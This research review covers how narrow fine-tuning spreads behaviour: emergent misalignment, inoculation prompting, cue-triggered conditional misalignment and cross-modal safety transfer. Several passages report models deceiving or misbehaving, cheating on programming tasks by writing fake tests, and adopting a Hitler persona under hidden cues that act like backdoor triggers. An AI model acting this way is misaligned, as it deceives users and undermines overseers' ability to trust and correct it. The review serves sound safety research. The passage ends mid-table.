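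Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a broader benchmark called EMERGE. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets, once each and in a single pass, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on 3,202 test items. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they divided the rise in its rate by the largest rise possible:

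shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relation to model size. A model with 8 billion parameters shifted more (0.236) than one with 32 billion from the same family (0.197).

Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design that let LoRA adjust the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have affected it less. The study also does not contradict a threshold for insecure code around 200 billion parameters, because its largest model has 70 billion.

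Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions across the eight models in EMERGE, but it caused a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A zero on ordinary questions does not rule out a change, since Betley and colleagues found that some apparently unaffected models misbehaved when they had to answer in code. Among pairs of models with equal rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour.

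### Reversing the damage

Emergent misalignment seems easy to undo. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, and about 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar number of correct health answers cut it to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues also retrained their misaligned models on good answers from one cell of the grid at a time, then tested them on a separate set of 240 prompts about 29 topics. Most cells brought the average misalignment rate close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. The choice of task therefore mattered much less for removing misalignment than for causing it.

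Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show that such a repair can be misleading. They trained one Qwen model on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. The first round caused misalignment, and about 40 safe examples were enough to reverse it. The model then appeared to be immune, because it stayed aligned when trained on the risky answers again.

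The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the second round of bad training caused misalignment again. The length difference explains the repair and the apparent immunity in this one model, but not the original misalignment, which they reproduced. The repairs of GPT-4o used different data, so this result does not show that they were also due to length. But the good answers in any repair set also differ from the bad ones in ways other than quality, and a model can learn from any of those differences.

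## Rewarding a style under one instruction

Developers often place a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before every conversation. They can limit the training of a behaviour to conversations with one particular system prompt. When the model is used, the prompt may be different even if the subject and task are the same as in training. Sometimes the behaviour appears only with the training prompt, and sometimes it also appears without it.

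### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT used to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI trained its models for this personality by reinforcement learning, with a reward for answers in the right style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The company has not published how many examples it used or how often it repeated them.

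Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. These figures imply about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response with the personality as without it. OpenAI then compared training answers that contained creature words with answers to the same problems that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

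A third of the mentions of "goblin" still appeared without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. Under softmax, adding d to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about e^d, whatever the probability was before. Equal proportional growth therefore suggests that training raised the score of "goblin" about equally with and without the prompt, and that almost none of the learning was specific to the prompt. The word could still be much more common with the prompt. For example, if the rates began at 78 per 10,000 responses with the prompt and 1 without it, tripling both would give 234 and 3.

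### Shared weights and reused answers

Training under the Nerdy prompt changes weights that the model also uses without it, so the model can start mentioning goblins without the prompt too. The habit can also spread through data, because OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as target answers in later fine-tuning. If these include rewarded answers that mention goblins, the fine-tuning teaches the word again, possibly without the Nerdy prompt. The model then mentions goblins more often, and those answers can enter the next dataset.

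The parallel rise during training supports direct transfer, but anything else in training that encouraged creature words under every prompt could also have caused it, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison run without the Nerdy reward. The evidence for reuse comes from GPT-5.5, whose fine-tuning data contained many answers with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI never offered Nerdy with this model, yet GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have received the faulty reward as well as the reused answers. Training one model with those answers and another without them would show how much reuse added.

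OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made these changes together, fewer mentions of goblins in later models would not show whether the reward or the data had contributed more. For GPT-5.5, the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the system prompt contained two instructions not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

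### The same habit under fifteen prompts

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the habit under controlled conditions, training on target answers instead of rewards. They fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins, with a separate run for each of 15 system prompts, and did the same for three other behaviours. They then compared how often each behaviour appeared under its training prompt and under other prompts.

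A Llama model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others, a gap of 9.6 points. In a run with a playful prompt, the gap was 61.9 points. A personality prompt can therefore keep a habit from spreading to other prompts much better than OpenAI's did. The gap tended to be larger when the training prompt moved the original model's representations further from their state with no system prompt. The correlation between the gap and this distance averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

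Earlier training can weaken this containment. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it under other prompts to agree with users' mistakes. The gap for agreeing with mistakes was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. In another experiment, they trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under the playful prompt as it would without the prompt. The gap for agreeing with mistakes then fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points, though the gap for goblins fell only to 51.3. OpenAI's models go through many stages of training, which may have left the Nerdy prompt less distinct from the default, but the company published nothing that would test this.

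### Asking for the unwanted trait

To stop an unwanted trait from spreading, inoculation prompting adds a request for that trait to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the request after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every example carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often wrote in capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model chose Spanish about 60% of the time, but when only the Spanish examples carried the prompt, it reliably chose French.

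The method also reduced emergent misalignment. A model trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example still learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. A placebo prompt about writing code, which did not mention errors, did not reduce the misalignment.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on four unwanted behaviours. The training data included 1,000 mathematics answers that agreed with the user and 24,000 rude but persuasive Reddit replies, each used once in training. Prompts that drew more of the unwanted behaviour from the model before training generally protected against it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth test, the model did not follow the instructions before training, so its responses did not predict how well a prompt would protect. Unexpectedly,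 "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

They explain the pattern with a simple formula:

rise in the trait without the prompt = k × (level in the training answers − level the prompt produces before training)

The constant k measures how much of the training effect carries over from the inoculation prompt to ordinary use. Suppose a model shows a trait at level 10 by default, the training answers show it at 80, and k is 0.9. A prompt that already raises the trait to 70 leaves a difference of 10, so training raises the default level by 9, to 19. An irrelevant prompt leaves the trait at 10, a difference of 70, so training raises the default level by 63, to 73. The loss slope is small if the prompt already makes the training answer probable, as with insecure code requested for teaching.

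The formula also predicts that the model may learn less of a wanted trait if the prompt raises that trait too. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers to about 1,700 instructions. When the answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training kept the model from becoming brief and preserved most of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept the model from becoming either, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

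### Is the prompt only a cue?

Inoculation might also work less selectively. A model could tie everything it learns to the presence of a fixed prompt, whatever the prompt means, and stop showing the learned behaviour when the prompt is removed.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found in *Shifting the Gradient* that this was not enough in their main experiment. Qwen2.5 7B scored 92 out of 100 for evil after three passes of training on malicious answers. Alternating among three inoculation prompts lowered the score to 32, while single neutral prompts left 95% of the trait and random sentences left 97%. Yet one fixed inoculation prompt protected better than several varied ones, and it also prevented the model from learning to write in capitals, a harmless habit. Both results suggest that the model tied some of what it learned to the exact wording of the prompt.

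*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) reports a larger effect of this kind. In some of its seven set-ups, irrelevant fixed prompts partly or fully suppressed the trained traits, but in the test with Spanish and capitals they made the traits spread more. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways usually restored the wanted trait but often brought back the unwanted one. Inoculation seems both to train the trait less strongly and to make it depend on the prompt. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between set-ups are uncertain.

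### Bad behaviour behind a cue

If a model ties a behaviour to its training context, tests without that context will miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies for emergent misalignment by adding cues from the training data to the test prompts. In this table's runs, the models saw each example once per training stage.

| Remedy and model | Cue in the test | Misaligned without cue (%) | Misaligned with cue (%) |
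|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | Fishing trip | 0 | 8.7 |
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good chat answers (GPT-4o) | Answer in a code template | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers (GPT-4o) | Answer in a code template | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Teaching materials | Near 0 | 7.1 |

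Later training on good answers worked better than mixing good and bad data. With the cue, about one answer in 240 was still misaligned after the later training, compared with more than one in five after mixing. The fishing figure comes from a single question, and two other questions with a sea theme gave 4.3% and 1.4%. The last row shows that a teaching cue can elicit misalignment, although Betley and colleagues' teaching control had seemed to prevent it. In GPT-4o the teaching cue produced only 0.3% misaligned answers, so the effect depends on the model.

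The most striking triggers came from inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 for seven passes on 90 questions with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. These 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a test question used that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs, as long as the test had no system prompt. Using the same prompt at test time raised the rate to almost 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. A different inoculation prompt had much narrower triggers, so these results don't show that such broad triggers are typical.

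An opposite instruction can work as a trigger if the model represents it much as it represents the training prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, using two Qwen models trained for one pass on bad advice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. Across many test prompts, the similarity of the model's hidden state to its average state in training predicted the misalignment rate with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the texts. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which inflates the result, but the advantage over text similarity was even larger when the trained behaviour was writing in capitals. The triggers form a generalisation gradient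 around the training prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), telling a model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised misalignment from 21% to 51%, although training had used an invented quarantine token instead of the ordinary word.

### Why the goblins leaked

The published part of the Nerdy prompt asks for playful language but does not mention creatures, so goblins were probably still fairly rare under it, and training had plenty of room to make them more common. An instruction also changes the effect of training with a reward differently from that of training on a target answer. Suppose a model shows a behaviour with probability p. Training on a target answer raises the behaviour's score in proportion to 1 − p. A reward acts only when the model produces the behaviour, so in the simplest form of reinforcement learning it raises the score on average in proportion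 to p(1 − p).

| Probability under the prompt | Push from a target answer | Average push from a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A prompt that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.1 weakens the push from a target answer by a tenth but makes the push from a reward about 90 times as strong. GRPO's rescaling would reduce this to roughly nine times. The Nerdy prompt may have strengthened the reward's push by making goblins more common without making them near certain. Inoculation succeeds most clearly in the bottom row, where both pushes are weak.

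Inoculation was a weak defence in Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, where a model could earn full reward on programming problems by writing a fake test. Without any defence the model cheated in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the test prompt, and with inoculation it still cheated in 23% to 45%. Anthropic had more success using inoculation to stop cheating from leading to broader misbehaviour, which is a different aim from stopping the cheating itself. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models also trained on their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's lowered misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%, but the same change did not help a Qwen model.

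As far as OpenAI has described it, the Nerdy training also lacked a contrast. The reward favoured mentions of creatures when the prompt was present, but there was no penalty for them without the prompt, so the training had no equivalent of the silence in Jenkins and Harrison's pigeon experiment. Zhao and colleagues supplied a contrast by penalising any change in the model's answers when there was no system prompt, much as holding the car text at 0 limited the spread in the four-feature model. In Qwen3-4B, goblin mentions fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts and rose from 56.0% to 61.0% under the training prompt.

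Confining a behaviour to a particular cue is desirable for an optional personality, but for dangerous behaviour it is conditional misalignment, because anyone who supplies the right cue can still elicit it. Some newer methods therefore try to narrow the set of cues. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues keep the inoculation prompt on examples that show the unwanted trait and give the clean examples neutral, unrelated or opposite prompts, so that the model learns which prompts should not trigger the trait. In *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (2026), Gautam and Shah instead add consistency training, which teaches a model to answer similarly whether or not a cue is present. They report that it efficiently reduces the misalignment that inoculation leaves behind.

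## Suppressing harmful answers in text or images and testing in the other

Developers have large collections of harmful text requests but far fewer that combine text with images, so they would save much work if safety training on text also covered images. It may do so, because the same language model within a vision-language model writes the answer whether or not the request includes an image. Most of the experiments train models on hundreds or thousands of harmful requests or unwanted facts, but one uses a single image.

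### Training on text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained two versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to stop answering harmful text questions. They changed only the language model's weights, then tested both versions on two sets of harmful requests that combined text with an image. LLaVA-1.5's harmful-response rate fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on the first set and from 37.5% to 1.8% on the second. LLaVA-1.6's fell to about 2% on both. These figures come from Llama Guard, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Three volunteers, who did not know which model had written each answer, found that LLaVA-1.5's rate on the first set fell from 92.0% to 7.7%.

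Training LLaVA-1.5 on images and text together gave worse rates on the same tests than training on text alone, 28.5% and 21.0%, and took 14.7 hours instead of 2.2. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that adding images brought no benefit and required up to six times as much computation.

The image dataset was also small and uniform, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of images. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to refuse a more varied set of image requests, without penalising harmful answers, the rates were 7.9% and 6.8%. The variety of the examples may therefore have mattered more than whether they used images or text.

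### Three ways of joining images to text

In July 2026, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested transfer in both directions. They trained models on either 1,500 harmful text requests or 1,500 harmful requests that included an image. Training lasted 1,000 steps with two examples per step, so a model saw each harmful example about 1.3 times on average. The loss, which Chakraborty and colleagues had also used, has three parts:

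loss = −0.5 × L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + D(original, trained)

The first part of the loss penalises the harmful answer by gradient ascent. The second trains the model on a fixed refusal as the target answer to the same request. The third keeps ordinary behaviour roughly fixed by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models' probabilities on ordinary inputs. Every harmful request came with both a penalty and a refusal, so the experiment cannot show which effect spread. Training on refusals alone can spread very widely, as the one-example repairs showed.

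The three models have similar language models but receive images differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses projection, the usual design, in which a projector puts image vectors into the same sequence as the words. InstructBLIP uses a query transformer, in which 32 learned vectors collect information from the image, and the language model receives only those 32 vectors for each image, however complicated it is. IDEFICS uses gated cross-attention, in which extra layers throughout the language model add image information to the words' representations without putting the image in the word sequence. Learned gates control how much is added.

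### Transfer in both directions

The table gives two measures for each test, before and after training. "Harmful" is the share of answers that Llama Guard classifies as harmful, and "not refused" is the share that contain none of 28 stock refusal phrases.

| Model | Text training, image test: harmful (%) | Text training, image test: not refused (%) | Image training, text test: harmful (%) | Image training, text test: not refused (%) |
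|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (projection) | 33.8 → 0.4 | 85.6 → 0.9 | 36.1 → 13.9 | 73.6 → 40.3 |
| InstructBLIP (query transformer) | 12.4 → 0.0 | 96.6 → 4.4 | 15.3 → 2.8 | 95.2 → 3.1 |
| IDEFICS (gated cross-attention) | 0.3 → 0.0 | 92.6 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 9.7 | 100.0 → 31.9 |

Training LLaVA on text to suppress harmful answers left a harmful-response rate of 0.4% on images, while training it on images left a rate of 13.9% on text. Image training lowered the rate on image requests from 51.1% to 2.4%, so the remaining harmful text answers reflect incomplete transfer rather than failed training.

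However, the two tests were not equally difficult. The test images were pictures of typed text, so the model had to read words, not recognise objects. The text test had only 72 prompts, so 13.9% is ten answers. Its prompts ranged from direct requests to academic questions and fiction, and some could be interpreted innocently. These differences may explain part of the asymmetry.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each joins images to text. In their account, the query transformer ties the two closely together, while projection lets the language model develop separate ways of handling them. But they tested only one model of each design, so other differences between the models could explain the results. The models also have different image encoders, and InstructBLIP's developers kept its language model frozen when they added images, while LLaVA's developers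 trained theirs further on image tasks, giving it more opportunity to learn to treat images differently.

The result for gated cross-attention is also unstable. The researchers repeated the same image training for another comparison. The harmful-response rates on text stayed close to those of the first run for LLaVA (16.7%) and InstructBLIP (2.8%), but the rate for IDEFICS was 1.4% instead of 9.7%. In the second run, gated cross-attention transferred at least as well as the query transformer.

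That other comparison restricted training to one part of the model at a time. Training only LLaVA's image encoder or only its projector left the harmful-response rate on text at exactly 36.1%. The rate could not have changed, because neither part affects the output for a text-only prompt. In InstructBLIP, though, training only the query transformer raised the rate on text from 15.3% to 27.8%, which suggests that its text prompts came with a placeholder image. If so, the test was not text-only, and InstructBLIP's nearly complete transfer is less impressive.

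### Why transfer might be stronger in one direction

The gradient kernel is symmetric, so a shared language model does not by itself make transfer stronger in either direction. The feature model from the first section shows that transfer can still be asymmetric if an image request also contains text. Suppose a text request has the features "harm" and "text", and an image request has "harm", "text" and "image". Lowering the output for the text request by 1 lowers each of its two weights by 0.5. The image request has both features, so its output also falls by 1. Lowering the output for the image request by 1 instead lowers each of its three weights by about 0.33, so the output for the text request falls by only about 0.67.

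The text and image requests share two features whichever one the model trains on, but part of the image training changes a weight that text requests never use. A real model trained on images could similarly learn to refuse partly because an image is present, a shortcut it couldn't learn from text training.

Measurements inside LLaVA fit this account. After text training, its representations of harmful images were still very similar to the originals (0.95, where 1 means no change), although it now refused almost all of the test images. Balaji and colleagues infer that text training changed the step at the end of the language model that turns representations into answers, which text and images share.

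The asymmetry is reversed when models unlearn facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, trained Qwen3-VL models to unlearn facts about 250 well-known people, places and other subjects, using 13,173 passages shown three times each. The text version of a passage named the subject, and the image version replaced the name with a picture. This table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy (%) on questions about those facts after negative preference optimisation (NPO), so lower scores mean more unlearning.

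| Training | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Text | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Images with text | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Training on text lowered accuracy by 35 points on text questions but only 12 on image questions. Training on images lowered it by 37 points on image questions and 22 on text questions. Training on images also transferred better than training on text with the three other unlearning methods that Liu and colleagues tried, and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

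The difference may come from what the image replaces. In the image tests for harmful requests, the model could still read the request as words. A picture of a person removes the name, and text training may have tied much of the change to that name. To answer a question about a pictured person, a model must recognise the person and recall the fact, and image training could weaken both steps. A text question would still depend on recall. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results count against a general rule that text training transfers better. Facts were also harder to suppress in another form than harmful answers, as with unlearning across languages.

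### Choosing which layers to train

Balaji and colleagues tried to improve transfer by training only the parts of the language model that seemed to matter for both media. They divided the model into blocks, each consisting of one trainable component in one layer. For each block, they computed gradients for 100 harmful examples in the training medium and 50 in the other medium, then used an approximate influence function to combine the gradients into a score. They trained only the highest-scoring blocks. They used the examples from the other medium to choose the blocks, but not to train them.

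With the top half of LLaVA's blocks trained on images, the harmful-response rate on text fell from 13.9% (ten answers) to 1.4% (one answer). With the top 30% of blocks trained, the rate fell from 2.8% to zero in InstructBLIP and from 9.7% to zero in IDEFICS. The improvement in IDEFICS may be mostly chance, since the second run had reached 1.4% without any selection.

It is unclear whether the influence scores caused the improvement. In LLaVA, training the top 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of blocks gave rates of 1.4%, 5.6%, 1.4% and 13.9% respectively, and the researchers picked the best setting for each model after seeing such results. They do not report a run with a random half of the blocks, so training fewer blocks might have helped regardless of which blocks were chosen.

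The score also discards the gradient's direction. To save computation, it reduces each block's gradient to two lengths, one for each of the small matrices that LoRA adds. Suppose a block's gradient is (3, 0) for an image request and (0, 3) for a text request. Their dot product is zero, so by the first-order rule a training step on one should not affect the other in that block. But both gradients have length 3, so a score based on lengths would rate the block highly. The method may therefore select blocks that respond strongly to both media even if the two responses are unrelated.

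### Nonsense answers and refused harmless images

Choosing blocks did not make LLaVA refuse more text requests. The share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 40.3% to 43.1%, while the harmful-response rate fell to 1.4%. So about 30 of the 72 answers had no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard did not rate them harmful. In some published examples, the model loops, repeating up to a dozen times that it does not know or understand, or echoing the question. Such answers give a user nothing dangerous, but they do not show that the model has learned to recognise harmful text. Llama Guard also missed 74% of the answers from trained models that human raters judged harmful, so the true rate may be well above 1.4%.

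It is less clear whether the models also refuse harmless images. After image training, accuracy on ordinary picture questions changed by less than one point in LLaVA and InstructBLIP but fell from 23.7% to 11.5% in IDEFICS. After text training, which had the most impressive transfer, Balaji and colleagues checked only ordinary text questions. The original models answered at most 10.5% of those correctly, so the test could hardly reveal damage. Chakraborty and colleagues tested ordinary pictures after text training, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy went from 68.2% to 68.5%. The model had clearly not started refusing every image, but it would be more likely to refuse some other harmless images than ordinary photographs.

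Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Words Before Pixels*. They trained LLaVA-1.5 with NPO on harmful examples in different forms, including text descriptions of the images, and tested it on harmful and harmless requests from the same dataset. The table gives the share of requests that the model refused or answered irrelevantly.

| Harmful training examples | Harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests (%) |
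|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 10.6 |
| 341 images | 35.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 images with text | 35.3 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 texts | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 texts and 500 images with text | 97.5 | 35.1 |

Every kind of training made the model fail more harmless requests. After training on images alone, the share of harmless requests it failed rose by 10.9 points, compared with 6.8 points for harmful requests, so there is no sign that this training taught the model to tell the two apart. After training on text alone, the share rose by 30.1 points for harmful requests and 15.4 points for harmless ones. Text training did suppress harmful answers selectively, but failures on harmless requests still rose about half as much. Testing only harmful requests would have made the transfer look better than it was.

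Yao and colleagues conclude that text often carries the stronger signal for unlearning. Their second experiment, in which they also converted the harmless training examples to text, supports this less well. The model trained on text refused or gave irrelevant answers to 46.3% of harmful requests, compared with 46.0% after training on images with text. Training on images with text made another model, InternVL3-8B, fail nearly all harmless requests.

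Even where suppression seems complete in both media, it can fail when the form of the input changes.

### Unlearning from one image

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing a single training example in *Single Image Unlearning*. They trained LLaVA to stop recognising a person or other subject in pictures, using one image of that subject. Their main example was Donald Trump. Training took six steps with four examples each. Some examples paired the image with questions and new answers, such as a false name, and others were text only, so the experiment used one image but several texts.

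The trained model with 7 billion parameters failed to recognise Trump in 99% of tests on new images, and the one with 13 billion failed in 90%. When training only penalised the correct answers, the failure rates were only 36% and 25%. When it taught the models to say that they did not know, the rates were 58% and 11%. Training on a single image can therefore change the answers for many other images of the same person, but the result depends heavily on what the model learns to say instead.

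The effect also spread from images to text. When Li and colleagues trained only on examples that included the single image, the model could forget facts about Trump as well as his appearance. They prevented this by adding text examples that stated who he was. They do not report how often the unwanted forgetting occurred.

The change could also depend on what else was in a picture. The trained model gave false names to both Trump and his wife when shown a photo of him with his family. When the researchers cropped the photo to show only his wife, the model named her correctly. They suggest it had used his identity to infer hers.

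Nonsense answers were a much larger problem when the researchers tried to remove 20 subjects together, with one image for each and 120 training steps. Measured by whether the model still recognised the subjects, the plain penalty succeeded in 100% of tests on new images. But the model answered every question by repeating the word "image" and scored zero on general picture tests. The researchers' own method succeeded in 97% of tests and kept answers readable.

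### Adding sound

Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal View Training*, turned each text question into speech and a picture of the printed words, and trained a model to give the same answer to all three versions. They also used this method to make a model unlearn facts about invented authors, and tested the result in text.

They explain the expected benefit by dividing each version's gradient into a part that comes from the content and a part that comes from the medium. If all the parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, then after training in n media

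share of the change due to content = n / (n + 1)

The share is one half for text alone and three-quarters for three media. The feature model gives the same shares. If training lowers the output by 1 for "dog" in text, speech and pictures, the dog weight falls by 0.75 and each medium's weight falls by 0.25. The output for a dog in a fourth medium would then fall by 0.75, compared with 0.5 after training on text alone.

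Adding speech and pictures to the text training improved unlearning in text. The average score for how closely the model resembled one that had never learned the facts rose from 13.8% to 27.1%. It reached 54.5% when training gave more weight to whichever medium had the highest loss, though results varied widely between runs. When the text training already included paraphrased questions, adding the other media brought no clear benefit, with scores of 14.2% and 8.8% compared with 13.8%. Because the model never trained on speech alone, these results do not show how far unlearning in speech would carry over to text.

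Mixing only images and text has also given inconsistent results. Yao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to rate how harmful COVID memes were, then to unlearn some of those ratings. The model still gave the original rating for 71.4% of the memes it was meant to forget after unlearning from 250 text examples, and for 81.0% after unlearning from 250 images with text. A mixture of 150 texts and 50 images with text lowered the share to 22.7%, despite using fewer examples. For harmful requests, however, a mixture worked less well than text alone. The model refused or gave irrelevant answers to 46.6% of the requests after unlearning from 500 examples of each kind, compared with 58.8% after unlearning from 1,000 texts.

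## Teaching skills and bad habits in one modality and testing in the other

Narrow training in one medium can also give a model a skill or a bad habit that appears in another. For skills, researchers have measured the effect of a single training example on image classifiers that can learn from both words and pictures. Most other experiments used thousands of examples of many tasks, so the training was narrow only in its medium.

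### A class name as a training example

A photo of a dog in a hat does not show a classifier whether it should learn dogs or hats, but the class name "dog" does. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodality Helps Unimodality*, therefore used class names as extra training examples. They started from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The classifier on top of CLIP gives class y the score

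score = w(y) · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the encoder's vector for the input x and w(y) is a list of weights for the class. Training adjusts only these weights, which end up as a weighted sum of the training vectors. The vector of a word can be part of this sum just as the vector of a photo can.

Suppose the training photo has the features dog, hat and image, and the weights for the label "dog" are the sum of the training vectors. After training on the photo alone, a new photo of a bareheaded dog and a photo of a cat in a hat both score 2, because each shares two features with the training photo. Adding the word "dog" to the training data, with the features dog and text, raises the weight on the dog feature to 2. The new dog photo then scores 3, while the cat photo still scores 2.

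The experiments covered 11 datasets, from pets to satellite photographs. Training lasted up to 12,800 steps, and half of each batch was names, so in a dataset with 100 classes each picture could come up about 500 to 2,000 times. With one picture per class, average accuracy was 36.7%, and adding the names raised it to 64.1%. Most of that rise did not come from combining words and pictures, since the names alone gave 58.8%. The two classifiers also started differently, one from random weights and the other from weights copied from the name vectors. A further experiment by Lin and colleagues allows a fairer comparison (accuracy in %):

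| Starting weights | One picture | One picture and the name | Two pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.6 | 48.4 | 48.9 |
| Copied from the names | 58.3 | 63.7 | 61.4 |

Adding the name to training on one picture added 11.8 points when the classifier started from a random initialisation and 5.4 when its initialisation already used the names. A name and a picture beat two pictures only in the second case. There, training on one picture without the name did not improve on the names alone. The picture helped when the name stayed in the training data, probably because the name kept the classifier from associating the class with accidental features of the picture.

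Sounds can serve as examples too, using an audio encoder that other researchers trained to match CLIP's space. On a test with 19 classes, such as roosters and chainsaws, one recording per class gave 31.2% accuracy on new recordings. Adding one picture per class raised this to 35.7%, although a classifier built only from pictures reached 34.2% on recordings. Sounds helped much less in classifying pictures, raising accuracy from 68.0% to 69.3%. Adding sounds to a classifier that had both pictures and names lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 82.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the audio encoder, which had much less training than CLIP and was less well matched to CLIP's space.

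### Text instructions and image questions

Unlike a classifier, a vision-language model that writes answers must learn to follow instructions. Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *MLAN*, tested whether such models could learn this from text alone. They joined an image encoder to each of two language models with 7 billion parameters, trained the projector between them on captions, and then fine-tuned the language model for one pass over 80,000 text examples. Average scores on four image tests rose from 36.7% to 49.5% with Llama 2 and from 43.3% to 51.3% with Vicuna, a version of Llama that had already been trained on text instructions. Training mostly on images gave 53.0% to 56.2%.

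The gains from text training varied by test. On AI2D, which asks multiple-choice questions about science diagrams, text training raised the Llama 2 model from 24.8%, about chance, to 52.7%. Two training mixtures made up mostly of images gave 48.5% and 54.8%. On GQA, which asks about objects in photographs and how they relate, text training gave 33.8% and both image mixtures gave 44.6%. Text training seems to have taught the model how to answer questions, and sometimes useful facts, more than how to examine pictures.

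*MLAN* (Tu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, gives a less optimistic account of the transfer. Each model was trained once on 186,000 examples, whatever the mix of media. The text examples came from more than 1,600 tasks. The table shows average scores (%) for models built on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Fine-tuning data | 3B, image tests | 3B, text tests | 8B, image tests | 8B, text tests |
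|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 58.8 | 49.6 | 66.5 |
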